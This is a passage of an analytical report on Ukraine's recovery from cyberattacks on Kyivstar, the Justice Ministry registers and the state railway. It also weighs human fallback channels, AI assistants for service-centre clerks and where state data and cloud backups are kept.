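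The other problem was capacity. Kyivstar served more than half the population, and its customers' requests to roam were already causing a surge of traffic at Vodafone. Many people also tried to top up Vodafone accounts, which overloaded the company's payment system and delayed payments, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Vodafone Ukraine struggles with app, payment failures after Kyivstar outage* (2023). The next day, at the SSU's request, the centre that manages Ukraine's telecom networks in wartime temporarily blocked roaming for Kyivstar customers to protect the other networks, as UNN's *Kyivstar subscribers blocked access to national roaming to avoid overloading other networks* reports.

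The SSU had reason to worry about overloading other operators. Vitiuk said that the hackers had hoped to hit Kyivstar several times in a row, and that other operators might not have withstood a longer overload. Blocking roaming protected the people who still had a connection, but it kept Kyivstar customers who had lost theirs from using another network.

National roaming therefore works best when an operator loses masts in one area but keeps its central systems. It was a poor fallback for a national outage that began in those systems, a clear case of common-cause failure. Operators could keep a copy, outside their main systems, of the subscriber data that roaming needs. This copy would be another target for spies, so it would need strong protection of its own. Operators could also agree to limit roaming to calls and texts, or to certain users such as doctors and repair crews, when capacity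 is short.

### The return of service and its cost

Kyivstar restored its services in stages. It started with voice calls at 6 p.m. on 13 December and hoped to restore data and texts within the next 24 hours, according to *Kyivstar starts restoring voice services on its network following widespread cyber-attack* (2023), an announcement by its parent company, VEON. VEON's *Kyivstar restores voice services across Ukraine* (2023) reports that calls were back nationwide on 14 December, when mobile internet returned to the first region, Ivano-Frankivsk. The company went slowly to avoid congestion. Mobile internet reached the rest of the country by 15 December, according to VEON's *Kyivstar restores mobile internet across Ukraine, reactivates international roaming* (2023).

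Kyivstar took much longer to restore text messaging than it had hoped. The service returned at 11 a.m. on 18 December, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kyivstar provides updates on service restoration efforts* (2023), which adds that home internet was still unreliable in Kyiv and some other places.

| Service | Back across the country | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 14 December | About 2 days |
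| Home internet | 14 December, with local faults for days afterwards | At least 2 days |
| Mobile internet | 15 December | About 3 days |
| Text messages | 18 December | About 6 days |
| All services | 19 December | About 7 days |

A service described as "restored" didn't always work for everyone. VEON announced on 15 December that international roaming was back, but Komarov says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Kyivstar mobile operator restores 100% of services* (2023) that roaming was the last service to return and was not fully restored until 19 December. On that day, 1% of base stations in government-controlled territory were still not working, according to VEON's *Kyivstar restores services in all categories* (2023). Measurements by NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, provide some outside confirmation of the broader timetable. They showed connectivity largely restored on 14 December, according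 to Antoniuk's *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of 'highest-impact' hacks of the war* (2023).

The company first expected to lose about $95 million of revenue in 2024, according to VEON's *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack*. In its audited accounts, VEON put the loss at $46 million and reported no material effect on its 2023 results. The $46 million came from offers such as a free month of service, which Kyivstar had no legal duty to give. It is therefore a poor measure of the harm to Ukraine, which included the sales that shops lost when card terminals failed and the time people spent looking for a connection. An operator that compares security spending only with its own losses will spend less than the country needs it to, which is a good argument for the state to set minimum standards or share the cost.

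### Comparing the attacks

| | Viasat | Kyivstar |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A working login to the VPN, obtained in an unknown way | Probably an employee's account |
| Time inside before the damage | About half a day, as far as Viasat could tell | At least seven months, according to the SSU |
| What the attackers destroyed | Data inside tens of thousands of modems | Thousands of virtual servers and computers |
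| Who else depended on it | Wind farms and some military users | Banks, air raid alerts and street lighting |
| How service returned | Customer by customer, over months | From the centre, in about a week |

Kyivstar lost far more of its central systems than Viasat did, but its customers got service back much sooner. Its engineers could rebuild those systems in a few places, and phones then reconnected automatically. Viasat largely stabilised its network within hours, but that didn't help customers whose modems no longer worked. When planning for recovery, a ministry should count the places someone would have to visit as well as the machines it might lose.

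The difference in how long the attackers were inside the two networks may be smaller than it looks. Colaluca said the attackers understood Viasat's network deeply in some respects, so they had probably studied it before the login on 23 February. Kyivstar would have had many chances to notice an intruder over seven months. Komarov said its protection systems couldn't recognise the new wiper, but that doesn't explain as well why they missed the attackers moving between accounts. He also admitted that the network was too centralised and planned to divide it into smaller zones with separate access controls. Colaluca acknowledged that better basic security could probably have prevented the simpler part of the Viasat attack.

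The evidence about the Viasat attack is stronger than the evidence about Kyivstar. SentinelOne examined the wiper, Enercon reported its own losses, and Britain, the United States and the EU all blamed Russia. Viasat is the only source for the login attempts and the movement through its network. For Kyivstar, almost everything about how the hackers got in and how long they stayed comes from the company or the SSU, and the hackers destroyed much of the evidence that could settle these questions. VEON reported that all investigations had ended by June 2024 and had analysed in depth how the attack worked, but its accounts don't include the findings. Kyivstar has an interest in presenting the attack as almost impossible to stop, and the SSU has an interest in presenting its own help as decisive.

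The two attacks show that a well-funded communications company can fail nationally, and that its failure can disrupt organisations that don't know they depend on it. Two cases can't show how often such attacks succeed, and although Kyivstar said it had repelled around 500 since the full-scale invasion began, it didn't explain what it counted as an attack. Russian hackers have also kept working on their tools. In 2024 analysts found AcidPour, a version of AcidRain that can wipe more kinds of device, although Slowik notes that nobody has confirmed its use in an attack.

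### Reaching a state service without the usual connection

Diia's AI assistant didn't exist when Kyivstar was attacked in December 2023. If it had, Kyivstar customers with no other connection couldn't have reached it, even if the model and Google's cloud were working perfectly. They couldn't have called the voice assistants on state telephone lines from their Kyivstar numbers either. Kyivstar is also helping to develop Ukraine's national language model, so one attack might eventually affect both a model and the network that carries its answers.

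The quickest solution in 2023 was to find another way online. Diia's instructions that morning told people to open the app on their home Wi-Fi. The national cybersecurity centre asked public institutions to open their Wi-Fi to everyone, and the Kyiv region pointed residents to its Invincibility Points, public shelters with internet access. This was sensible advice, but officials didn't publish how many people connected. Whether it worked also depended on who supplied the Wi-Fi. Kyivstar's home internet was down too, so customers who bought both services from it lost both. Service centres could offer a more reliable connection if each had lines from two companies that didn't share cables.

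Diia also told people to download their documents while they had Wi-Fi. A saved identity document is useful without a connection if the person checking it accepts the saved copy. But people received this advice after the network had failed, when those who most needed it were least able to follow it. The app could save the most important documents automatically and show when it last updated them. There is no published count of how many people had saved copies that day or how often banks and officials accepted them.

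People can't use an offline copy to apply for a benefit or get an answer about a new rule. Diia could store short answers to the most common emergency questions on the phone, including which documents a person needs after losing her home and where the nearest service centre is. A small language model on the phone could phrase these answers more flexibly, but it would use more battery and could still get them wrong, with no connection to check them. Fixed text would be better for most of these answers.

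A plain text version of the AI assistant could work on a network that is too slow for the full portal, because a typed question takes very little data, much less than a voice conversation. The assistant's voice mode should switch to text when the connection is poor. The ministry could easily test this by slowing down a phone's connection and recording which services users can still complete.

After the Kyivstar attack, text messages returned three days later than mobile internet, which made them the wrong fallback. Any service that relied on a code sent by text would have kept Kyivstar customers out even after they got back online. Texts work on old phones and need no mobile internet, so they may still help when masts are working but data is slow. A single message in Ukrainian holds only 70 characters, enough to confirm that an office has received an application but not to explain the rules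 for compensation.

Radio avoids the mobile network, and a battery-powered set works during a power cut. Officials could use it to tell people which counters are open or that a register is down, but it can't identify a listener or issue a document. The Kyivstar outage provides little evidence of how well such broadcasts would work, since the documented substitute for failed sirens was a police car with a loudspeaker. Radio is also less dependable near the front, where Russian jamming has at times cut commanders off from their soldiers.

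People also need to know about these options before they lose their connection. A guide by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine and the agency that protects state networks starts with a chapter on saving a phone's battery and has separate chapters on the failure of mobile networks, Wi-Fi and cable internet. Service centres should hand out the guide on paper, because people can't download it once their phones have lost signal.

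Power cuts require different preparations from cyberattacks. Kyivstar had invested more than $24 million in backup power over two years by July 2024, when VEON (2024) announced a second round of spending because blackouts were getting longer. The plan included critical facilities that need at least three days of generating capacity. This would keep the centre of the network running, but customers would still lose service if the batteries at nearby masts ran out.

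VEON's announcement describes spending and plans, but not how long the network lasted in real blackouts. In 2025, Kyivstar named satellite service direct to ordinary phones, through Starlink, as a priority. This could help where masts have lost power, but might not in a repeat of the December 2023 attack if Kyivstar's central systems still had to identify the phones. To show what its generators and batteries achieve, Kyivstar could publish the share of base stations in each region still working 4, 12 and 72 hours into each major power cut. The digital ministry could use those figures to decide which service centres most need their own generator and satellite link.

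## Attacks on registers and railway ticketing, and the return to human staff

A service centre with its own generator and satellite link can still do very little when the register it needs is down. Clerks, notaries and registrars faced this problem for weeks after hackers attacked the Justice Ministry's registers in December 2024. Three months later, an attack on the state railway, Ukrzaliznytsia, stopped online ticket sales, but ticket counters kept working. Comparing the two cases helps explain when human staff can replace a digital service.

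### A month without registers

The Justice Ministry is responsible for about 60 databases, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. On 19 December, attackers brought down the registers, which a state enterprise called National Information Systems operates. The head of the State Service of Special Communications told a meeting that the attackers had prepared in advance and broken in by spreading malicious software, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine's Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The suspects include a group linked to Russian military intelligence. In March 2025 the justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said that investigators knew who was responsible and how the attack had worked, but she gave no details (Bodnia, *Safeguards against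 hackers*, 2025).

*Russia's biggest cyber attack on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2024) reports that the hackers claimed to have destroyed all the data they reached, including backup copies on servers in Poland. The first deputy justice minister, Mykola Kucheriavenko, said that the ministry had backups and had lost no information. The ministry did restore the registers, but in April 2026 an SSU representative told parliament's digital transformation committee that there had been a real threat of losing the data.

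In 2025, attackers overwrote a Ukrainian bank's files with "zov", a Russian pro-war slogan, and damaged every backup, so the bank lost the data for good. The case appears in the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's review of the country's cybersecurity that year, *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*.

The ministry restored its registers in stages. The dates below come mainly from Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* and Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025).

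| Registers | Working again | Time without them |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of attorney, inheritance and notarial forms | 30 December | 11 days |
| Births, marriages and deaths | 4 January | 16 days |
| Companies and sole traders | 9 January | 21 days |
| Property, debt enforcement, bankruptcy and others | 20 January | 32 days |

The main online services of the company register followed on 10 January, according to NikVesti's *Ministry of Justice restores operation of all major services*. The ministry had kept to the order that Kucheriavenko announced on 23 December, but the work took longer than predicted. On 24 December a regional justice official expected it to last about two weeks, according to NikVesti's *The Ministry of Justice says it will take 2 weeks to restore*. Only the first two groups of registers were back when those two weeks had passed.

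The recovery was still incomplete on 20 January. Notaries had only limited access to the property register, and the ministry was still reconnecting the tax service, the Pension Fund, the border guard and other agencies that draw on its data. Diia users were to get their access back later.

### What could go onto paper

Registry offices recorded births, marriages and deaths by hand during the outage, but property deals stopped. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, explains that nobody could buy, sell, give away, mortgage or take a long lease on property without access to the register. eVidnovlennia, the state's compensation programme for damaged and destroyed homes, worked only in a limited way, according to the Ukrainian website recovery.win.

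The difference lies in what an official has to check. A registrar can record a birth from the hospital's document and the parents' passports without looking at anyone else's entry. A notary handling the sale of a flat must know that the seller still owns it and that no bank or court has a claim on it, which only an up-to-date register shows. Marriage falls in between, because a registrar working on paper can't easily find out whether one of the couple is already married.

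A ministry could sort its services by this test before an attack. It can prepare paper forms for services where an official only needs to see the person's own documents. If the official must know what everyone else has registered, extra clerks won't help much, and the ministry would do better to spend the money on restoring the register faster.

Slovakia's land registry had a similar experience that January. After the largest cyberattack in the country's history, it shut down its systems and closed its offices, and zoning and construction work stopped across the country. People could not apply at a counter either, because the staff used the same data as the website.

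### Checking the copies and entering the paper

Restoring the registers took so long mainly because the ministry no longer trusted its own equipment. Serhii Lypka, acting head of National Information Systems, told Bodnia that the attack had targeted the infrastructure and that his staff could trust none of its components. They rebuilt all of it from scratch and started the registers last. The ministry had planned a day for validating the backups. Staff then loaded the data from the latest online copies, which Lypka said were up to date at the time of the attack.

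If Lypka is right, the recovery restored almost all the data but was slow. For a property register, losing data is worse than a long outage, because a family whose purchase has vanished from the register has a much bigger problem than one that has to wait a month to buy a flat.

Checking a backup for malicious software doesn't show whether its entries are true. Lypka said that nobody had reported deleted or altered information since the restoration, but this is weak evidence because it depends on owners looking. Baker McKenzie advised owners to check their entries and keep their title documents ready, but a soldier at the front or a refugee in Germany may not check for years.

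False entries were already a danger before the attack. Nataliia Kazaieva, who heads a commission on digital matters at the Notary Chamber, described bots that made changes in the registers through notaries' accounts, faster than any person could. A bot can take over a notary's computer and use her password and security token, so the register treats it as a legitimate user. About 7,000 notaries and more than 2,000 registrars have access. Restoring the latest copy of a register would also restore any false entries made through their accounts.

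The ministry could test for this by comparing a random sample of restored entries with notaries' paper files. If staff checked 3,000 entries and found none false, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was false. That would rule out widespread tampering but could easily miss the theft of 20 flats. To catch thefts on that scale, the ministry could message every owner whose entry changed in the months before the attack to ask whether the change was real.

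Notaries also had to enter the acts they had done on paper during the outage, which covered about seven working days. When the first three registers returned, the ministry said that all these acts would be in the registers within five business days, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*. If notaries had worked at their normal pace during the outage, they would have had to enter 1.4 days' worth of old acts each day on top of the new ones, or 2.4 times the usual amount. The real load was probably lighter, because they couldn't do everything on paper.

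For the last group of registers, the ministry let bailiffs and the state enforcement service update their data while notaries' access to the property register stayed limited. This presumably prevented an owner from selling a flat before a bailiff had recorded a court's claim on it. The order of entry matters in any reconciliation, and staff can get that order right only if each paper record shows the date and time.

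Logs matter for the same reason. A police investigator described a notary who blamed hackers for a suspicious change to a register. The notary's computer contained malware that allowed remote access, but someone had installed it two days after the change. The police would have had much more trouble disproving such a story if they had only paper notes taken during an outage.

### The same operator under a new law

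Accounts differ on what happened to National Information Systems. The Record reported that the ministry had ended its cooperation with the enterprise. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the ministry ended its cooperation only with the enterprise's head, and Yarmolenko and Gusiev (2025), in *The state is reforming cyber defense after a large-scale hack*, also describe his dismissal. The second account is almost certainly right, because the SSU's representative still named the enterprise as the registers' administrator in April 2026. He said it had greatly improved its security through its own measures. The ministry also had the enterprise audited for the first time, which should have happened earlier because the enterprise holds the country's property records.

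Parliament passed a new cybersecurity law on 27 March 2025, while the railway was still recovering from its own attack. The EU had made this reform a condition of its financial aid for the first quarter of 2025, so Ukraine might well have passed the law without either attack. Kotliarov and Tsyba (2025), in *Ukraine Enacts New Cybersecurity Law*, describe its main changes. Owners of critical state systems must keep secure backups and report serious incidents, and suppliers must take security measures proportionate to the risk. A public body can now declare that its own system meets the requirements, whereas previously the State Service of Special Communications had to certify it.

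This change makes the people who run a system responsible for its safety, but a ministry with a weak system may declare it safe anyway. The service still inspects systems and sets the standards, and some critics think it has gained too much power. The law also lets officials restrict access to the technical details of an attack, which Kostiantyn Korsun, the first head of CERT-UA, thinks could hide incompetence. Restricting them could also stop other agencies learning from the attack, though publishing every detail immediately would help the next attacker.

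The government approved many of the detailed rules only at the end of 2025, and practice has lagged behind them. In April 2026 an official told the parliamentary committee that the country needed about 70,000 people to run cybersecurity in its organisations. After the two attacks, the national cybersecurity centre decided that agencies must keep backups of state data inside Ukraine, in addition to any copies abroad.

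The changes Kotliarov and Tsyba describe are all meant to protect or restore computers. None would give clerks a way to work while the computers are down.

### Four days at the ticket counter

Ukrzaliznytsia's website and app failed on Sunday 23 March 2025. The company first called it a technical failure and told passengers to buy tickets at stations or on trains, then confirmed a cyberattack a day later. With civilian flights grounded, the railway is the main way to travel long distances in Ukraine, and passengers bought 86% of their tickets online in 2024, according to The Record's *Ukraine's state railway restores online ticket sales after major cyberattack*.

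By Monday morning there were long lines at Kyiv's main station. Dysa and Balmforth report in *Ukraine sees Russian effort to sow chaos as cyberattack hits rail service* that booking offices had tickets only for travel up to Tuesday. On Wednesday the counters were still selling tickets only for that day and the next, according to UNN's *Train tickets are still available through ticket offices*.

The railway's chairman, Oleksandr Pertsovskyi, says in UNN's *"Ukrzaliznytsia" announced when online services will be restored after a large-scale cyberattack* that it soon had 18 ticket windows open in Kyiv instead of 8. By Wednesday 26 March the main station alone had 27, some reserved for soldiers and people with disabilities. The Kyiv Independent's *'89 hours of non-stop work'* (2025) describes clerks who had spent several nights at the station and others who had come from quieter stations such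 as Bila Tserkva, 90 kilometres away. When an air raid alert sounded at 21:03, passengers moved to the shelter, and the clerks went on selling tickets in the underground passage.

Pertsovskyi, speaking for the railway, said that buying a ticket took 15 minutes on average, but the newspaper found queues lasting hours and a 58-year-old woman who had waited five hours for a ticket to her medical treatment. His average may have covered the whole country, including small stations with no queue, and he was speaking on an earlier day. A national average is little use to someone queuing in Kyiv. The railway could have published waiting times by station, so that people could choose when and where to buy tickets.

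The trains ran almost normally, with 96% arriving on time over the four days. Pertsovskyi said the company had cancelled none and had switched some electronic systems to backups. Freight customers had more trouble, because staff had to process shipping documents on paper, which took longer and needed more people.

The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian Railways cyberattack resembles Russian tactics, cybersecurity official says* reports that the attackers had designed their malware around the railway's infrastructure. The national review attributes the attack to Sandworm. Specialists checked the railway's backups for hidden malicious code before using them. Kyivstar and the Justice Ministry, both earlier victims of cyberattacks, helped with the recovery.

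Online sales returned on the morning of 27 March, after 89 hours. At first passengers could buy and refund tickets only for the next 20 days, according to Balachuk (2025), in *Ukrainian railways resume online ticket sales after cyberattack*. According to NV's *Ukrainian Railways restore online ticket sales after major cyberattack* (2025), heavy demand disrupted the app, so the company moved to a new platform, and by 29 March it reported stable sales and no queues at the counters. By 1 April it had restored 90% of its online passenger services. Repairs ended only on 8 May, when payments for transport also returned to normal.

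### How much the counters could carry

The amount of demand left unserved at the end of an outage depends on how long it lasts and how much the counters can handle:

Unserved demand = T × (1 − k)

As an illustration, if the ticket counters could serve half of normal total demand, the 89-hour outage (3.7 days) would leave about 1.9 days' demand unserved. Ukrzaliznytsia carried 13.52 million passengers in the first half of 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrzaliznytsia increases passenger traffic by 1.2% in H1 2025* (2025), or about 75,000 a day. The unserved demand would therefore be roughly 140,000 journeys.

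Half is a demanding assumption. If 86% of sales are normally online, the counters handle the other 14% and would have to sell 3.6 times as many tickets as usual to reach half of normal sales. The table estimates how much extra windows would increase counter sales. It assumes that Kyiv's 8 usual windows sell 14% of its tickets and are fully busy, and that every extra window sells as fast for the same hours.

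| Windows open | Share of normal demand served | Days of demand unserved after 89 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 3.2 |
| 18 | 32% | 2.5 |
| 27 | 47% | 2.0 |
| 57 | 100% | 0 |

These figures are illustrative, and the counters may well have done better. The usual windows probably had quiet hours before the attack, and the clerks worked much longer shifts during it, but people who normally use an app may take longer to serve at a window. Still, the table helps explain the long queues, since more than tripling the number of windows would have covered less than half of normal demand.

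The railway reduced the pressure in two other ways, neither of which required new ticket windows. It sold tickets only for the next day or two, so people who had to travel soon didn't have to queue with those planning later journeys. Train crews could also seat passengers who hadn't managed to buy a ticket and issue one on the spot.

A backlog also takes time to clear after the main channel returns. If the restored website could meet 1.5 times normal demand, clearing a backlog of 1.9 days' demand would take nearly four days. The railway reported no queues after two days, so either its website had more capacity than that, or many customers had boarded without tickets, changed their plans or given up.

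People who need a register can't give up in the same way. A passenger who can't get a ticket before her train leaves no longer needs the seat, but parents still have to register a birth, however long they wait. A ministry planning for a register outage should therefore expect nearly all the delayed requests to arrive once the register is working again.

### What a human channel needs

A human channel needs more than a person behind a desk. The table compares how the two cases met the main requirements.

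| Requirement | Justice Ministry registers | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Registrars and notaries already in place | More windows, with clerks from quieter stations |
| Training | Registrars had to record events by hand | Clerks already sold tickets every day |
| Authority to decide | Some notarial acts, but no property deals | Crews could seat people without tickets |
| Offline records | None good enough for a property deal | Not tested, because the seat database survived |
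| Forms | Paper records of births, marriages and deaths | Paper tickets and freight documents |
| Later reconciliation | Five business days for notarial acts | More than six weeks until transport payments were normal |

The railway was short of staff more than anything else, whereas staff were the registers' smallest shortage. Ukrzaliznytsia coped by working people to exhaustion. One administrator, who had 35 years' experience and normally worked at a desk, worked a 24-hour shift starting at 8 a.m. People will do that for four days, but nobody could have run the registers that way for a month. A plan for a longer outage should name in advance enough people to work normal shifts.

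The railway's best decision was to let front-line staff use their judgement. Conductors could accept a picture of a ticket, or even a payment receipt, when they couldn't scan the original. If a conductor let someone travel without a valid ticket, the company lost the price of a ticket. Notaries should have less freedom to use their own judgement, because a family could lose its home if a notary wrongly approved a sale.

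The railway also succeeded for a technical reason that may not apply to another agency. According to Balachuk, the central ticketing system that runs all the counters and the database of sold seats both withstood the attack, so the clerks worked with computers throughout. If the attackers had destroyed the central system, a clerk in Lviv couldn't have known which seats a clerk in Kyiv had already sold. The railway might have given each station a fixed block of seats on each train, but nobody has tested how well that would work at this scale.

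The railway case is good evidence that an organisation can quickly move a lot of demand to its counters, but it does not show that the organisation could have managed without its central system. In the register case, which was closer to losing the central system, the counters largely failed for any service that depended on existing entries.

### Service centres and AI for their staff

For most state services, the human alternative is the local service centre. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine said in July 2026 that there were more than 5,300 service points, covering 90% of municipalities. Their staff could easily issue the income certificates that Diia.AI had been producing, which up to March 2026 numbered fewer than one a day for every 100 service points. Replacing the whole of Diia would be far harder, as replacing the railway's app was.

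The centres have also become more dependent on computers. The ministry has been reducing paperwork, and the centres' Vulyk software has made some certificates unnecessary. This normally saves visitors a trip, but when the registers are down, visitors arrive without the papers that could have proved their case.

In June 2026 the government decided to let centre staff use AI through the national platform where they look up rules and take courses. The Ministry of Digital Transformation says the AI will give staff accurate real-time hints about any service, search thousands of laws and regulations, and minimise the human factor. In its explanatory note to the draft decision, the ministry described the AI's output more modestly as advisory explanations. Developers were still building the assistant in July.

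An advisory tool is a reasonable place to begin. Clerks deal with many rules, and a clerk who can find the right paragraph in seconds will make fewer mistakes than one who relies on memory. She also sees the visitor's documents and can notice when the tool's answer doesn't fit them. Because she stays involved in each case, she is less likely to lose her skills.

But the counter is supposed to work when Diia doesn't, and AI could make both depend on the same systems. The state enterprise DIIA runs both the Diia portal and the staff platform, and under the ministry's draft rules it decides, with the ministry's agreement, how staff may use AI on that platform. The draft doesn't name a model or a hosting company. If the ministry chose the same model and cloud that Diia.AI uses, one outage could disable both the citizens' assistant and the clerks' assistant.

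Losing an AI adviser is much less serious than losing a register, because clerks can still work, only more slowly. Suppose that AI cuts the average case from 20 minutes to 15. Each clerk could then handle four people an hour instead of three, and the centre might manage with fewer staff. When the AI failed, the centre would lose a quarter of its capacity just as more people came in.

Shared mistakes could do more damage than shared outages. A woman who doubts Diia.AI's answer that she doesn't qualify for housing compensation might ask a clerk at a service centre. If the clerk's AI assistant uses the same model and reference texts, it may well give the same wrong answer, and she would probably believe it the second time. An attacker who corrupted those texts could make both systems give wrong answers at once.

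The ministry also wants the AI to reduce the number of questions that clerks send to other authorities, which would save time because many of them are repetitive. But if the questions stopped and departments therefore moved the specialists who answer them to other work, clerks would have nobody to ask during an outage.

The ministry's budget for the draft makes little allowance for such problems. It puts the cost at 15.1 million hryvnias in 2026, when 6,000 people would use the platform, and 3.3 million a year afterwards. The ministry answered "no" to whether staff will need basic training, and listed the risks as absent in every year from 2026 to 2029. That can't be right for a tool that gives legal explanations to officials.

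The fixes are fairly cheap. Each centre could keep a regularly updated offline guide to its most urgent services, with the forms and the names of people to call. The clerks' assistant could use a different model from Diia.AI's, preferably one that runs in Ukraine. When a visitor appeals against something Diia.AI told them, clerks should read the rule itself and decide without the AI. Any exercise that disconnects Diia.AI should switch off the clerks' assistant too.

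### The right to deal with a person

Ukrainian law already protects paper applications to some extent. The 2012 law on administrative services lets people apply in person or by post as well as electronically, and the law on administrative procedure, in force since December 2023, accepts oral and written applications. A ministry would therefore find it hard to offer an ordinary administrative service only through a chat without changing the law or finding an exception.

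EU law gives people no general right to a non-digital public service, but some EU laws come close. The 2024 regulation on digital identity makes the EU's new identity wallet voluntary and forbids disadvantaging people who don't use it. The data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and in many cases lets people ask for human intervention. That protects someone whose application a machine has rejected, but it doesn't oblige a government to keep a staffed counter open.

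National courts have sometimes gone further. In 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the government could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who struggled with the system and offered another way to apply for those who still couldn't use it.

These rules exist mainly for people who can't or don't want to use a digital service. They are valuable for that purpose but help much less in an attack. A couple buying a flat in Kyiv in December 2024 had the right to visit a notary in person, but the notary still couldn't complete the sale.

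A right designed for outages would have to cover what happens after the person reaches the desk. The clerk should give them a dated receipt that keeps their place in the queue and counts as an application made on time, because many legal claims expire. An heir in Ukraine, for example, normally has six months to accept an inheritance and shouldn't lose it because the register was down in the last week. A person who disputes an AI's answer also needs access to an official who can change the outcome.

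### Whether it is worth the cost

Keeping a human channel ready costs money that a country at war could spend on air defence. Most of the extra capacity would usually sit unused, and mobilisation has made workers scarce. Ukraine moved services online partly because officials used to ask for bribes, and giving clerks more discretion in emergencies could bring back some of that bribery.

The railway had spare windows and could borrow trained people from elsewhere, and this reserve cost it very little before the attack. The objection is correct that permanently employing enough clerks for 57 windows would be wasteful when 8 are normally enough, but the railway didn't do that.

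A ministry could build a similar reserve from its own office workers. If 1,000 of them each spent two days a year practising at a service centre, the ministry would give up 2,000 working days, about as many as nine full-time clerks work in a year. It would then have 1,000 people who knew how to take an application by hand. They would be slower than regular clerks, and some couldn't leave their own jobs in a crisis, but even half of them would help.

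The risk of bribery is another reason to record what clerks do in an outage and let them make only reversible decisions. Even if clerks had no authority, people might pay bribes to get to the front of a five-hour queue. Serving urgent cases first under published rules, as the railway did for soldiers and people with disabilities, reduces the opportunity for such bribes.

Only some services deserve this effort. People can't wait a month to register a death, give a relative power of attorney before an operation or replace lost identity papers, but they can usually wait that long to change a company's address. For less urgent services like that, the ministry could simply announce the outage and guarantee that nobody will miss a deadline because of it.

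## Who controls the data, the servers and the models

Even a state with hundreds of trained spare clerks may be unable to serve anyone if a missile destroys its registers or a supplier switches off the software that reads them. Its protection depends on physical, legal and technical control. The servers' location determines whose missiles and soldiers can reach them. The jurisdictions the operator falls under determine which governments and courts can order it to hand over data or stop work. The technical ability of the state's own staff determines whether they could keep the system running if the supplier left.

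A ministry may control the data, the servers or the model without controlling all three. Google's Gemma model, used in the licensing system ePermit, runs in a Ukrainian data centre from files that the economy ministry can copy. Google therefore couldn't easily switch it off, but a Russian missile could destroy the data centre. A copy of Diia on Amazon's cloud abroad is much safer from missiles, but Amazon has to obey American law. The digital ministry has the least control over Gemini, the model behind Diia.AI, because it doesn't have the model's files and can't run it without Google.

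### How Ukraine's data moved abroad

Before the war, Ukrainian law required certain state data to stay on servers inside the country. A week before the invasion, parliament passed a law on cloud services. Amazon writes that parliament changed the requirement then, but the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine says the law took effect only seven months later. Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* describes the quicker measures that the government and parliament took in March.

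| Date | Legal instrument | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2022 | Law on Cloud Services | Set general rules for state use of the cloud, in force from 16 September |
| 12 March 2022 | Government Resolution 263 | Let state and local authorities move their systems to clouds abroad |
| 15 March 2022 | Law 2130-IX | Allowed backups abroad, including in embassies, and let agencies run registers on foreign clouds |
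| 30 December 2022 | Government Resolution 1500 | Set detailed rules for consent, encryption and keys |
| February 2025 | New government resolution | Let data stay abroad after the war |

On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who runs Amazon's work with governments, met Ukraine's ambassador in London. The Los Angeles Times article *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* describes them listing the most important data with pen and paper, including the population, property and tax records. Amazon then flew suitcase-sized storage devices called Snowballs from Dublin to Kraków. They reached Ukraine by Sunday 27 February, two weeks before Resolution 263. Any official who copied a register onto a Snowball in those two weeks seems to have acted before the new rules allowed it. That was probably the right decision, but a state shouldn't have to rely on officials being willing to take that risk.

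Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reports that Amazon delivered three Snowball storage devices in the first days, each able to hold 80 terabytes. Their combined capacity of 240 terabytes was 2.4% of the 10 petabytes that Amazon said it had received by that summer, so the rest must have travelled over networks or on later trips.

The 10 petabytes are also a poor measure of how much state data Ukraine saved. They came from 24 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies, as well as 42 government authorities. PrivatBank alone moved 4 petabytes, along with 270 applications, in less than 45 days. The digital ministry later described the 10 petabytes instead as storage space that Ukraine could use for register backups.

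Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, told an Amazon conference in 2022 that the company's decision had "saved the Ukrainian government and economy". Russia did attack and seize Ukrainian data centres. The best evidence for Fedorov's claim would be a register that Ukraine had lost at home and restored from Amazon's copy, but neither he nor Amazon named one.

### The rules and the present backups

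Resolution 1500 gives the agency that owns a register most of the responsibility for its foreign copies. According to the text from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, the agency needs the consent of the security service (SSU), which has ten working days to answer. The agency must encrypt confidential data in the backups, and only the agency and the register's administrators may hold the keys. Under these rules, state secrets and other official-use information can't leave the country.

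Two parts of the resolution look weak. Each agency decides how often to make backups, so it could comply by making one a month and then lose a month of entries in an attack. The resolution also lets a "technical administrator" hold the keys and uses "technical administration" to describe the foreign cloud company's service, so it could be read as letting that company hold them. The government probably doesn't intend this, but it should say so clearly.

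Law 2130-IX and Resolution 1500 required agencies to bring their systems and backups back to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law. dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* reports that the February 2025 resolution removed this requirement. By then Ukraine had moved more than 100 registers and other systems to the cloud. But a government resolution can't override a law, and the version of Law 2130-IX in force in November 2023, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine reproduces, required systems and backups to return. Unless parliament has since changed the law, agencies could face conflicting instructions when the war ends.

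dev.ua's *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud* gives the ministry's account of its backups in April 2025. Diia copied its data and applications to Amazon's cloud every day. It also used data centres in different places, from different companies, with internet connections from several operators. Microsoft, Oracle and Google provided cloud services too, and the Polish government set up separate equipment for the tax register.

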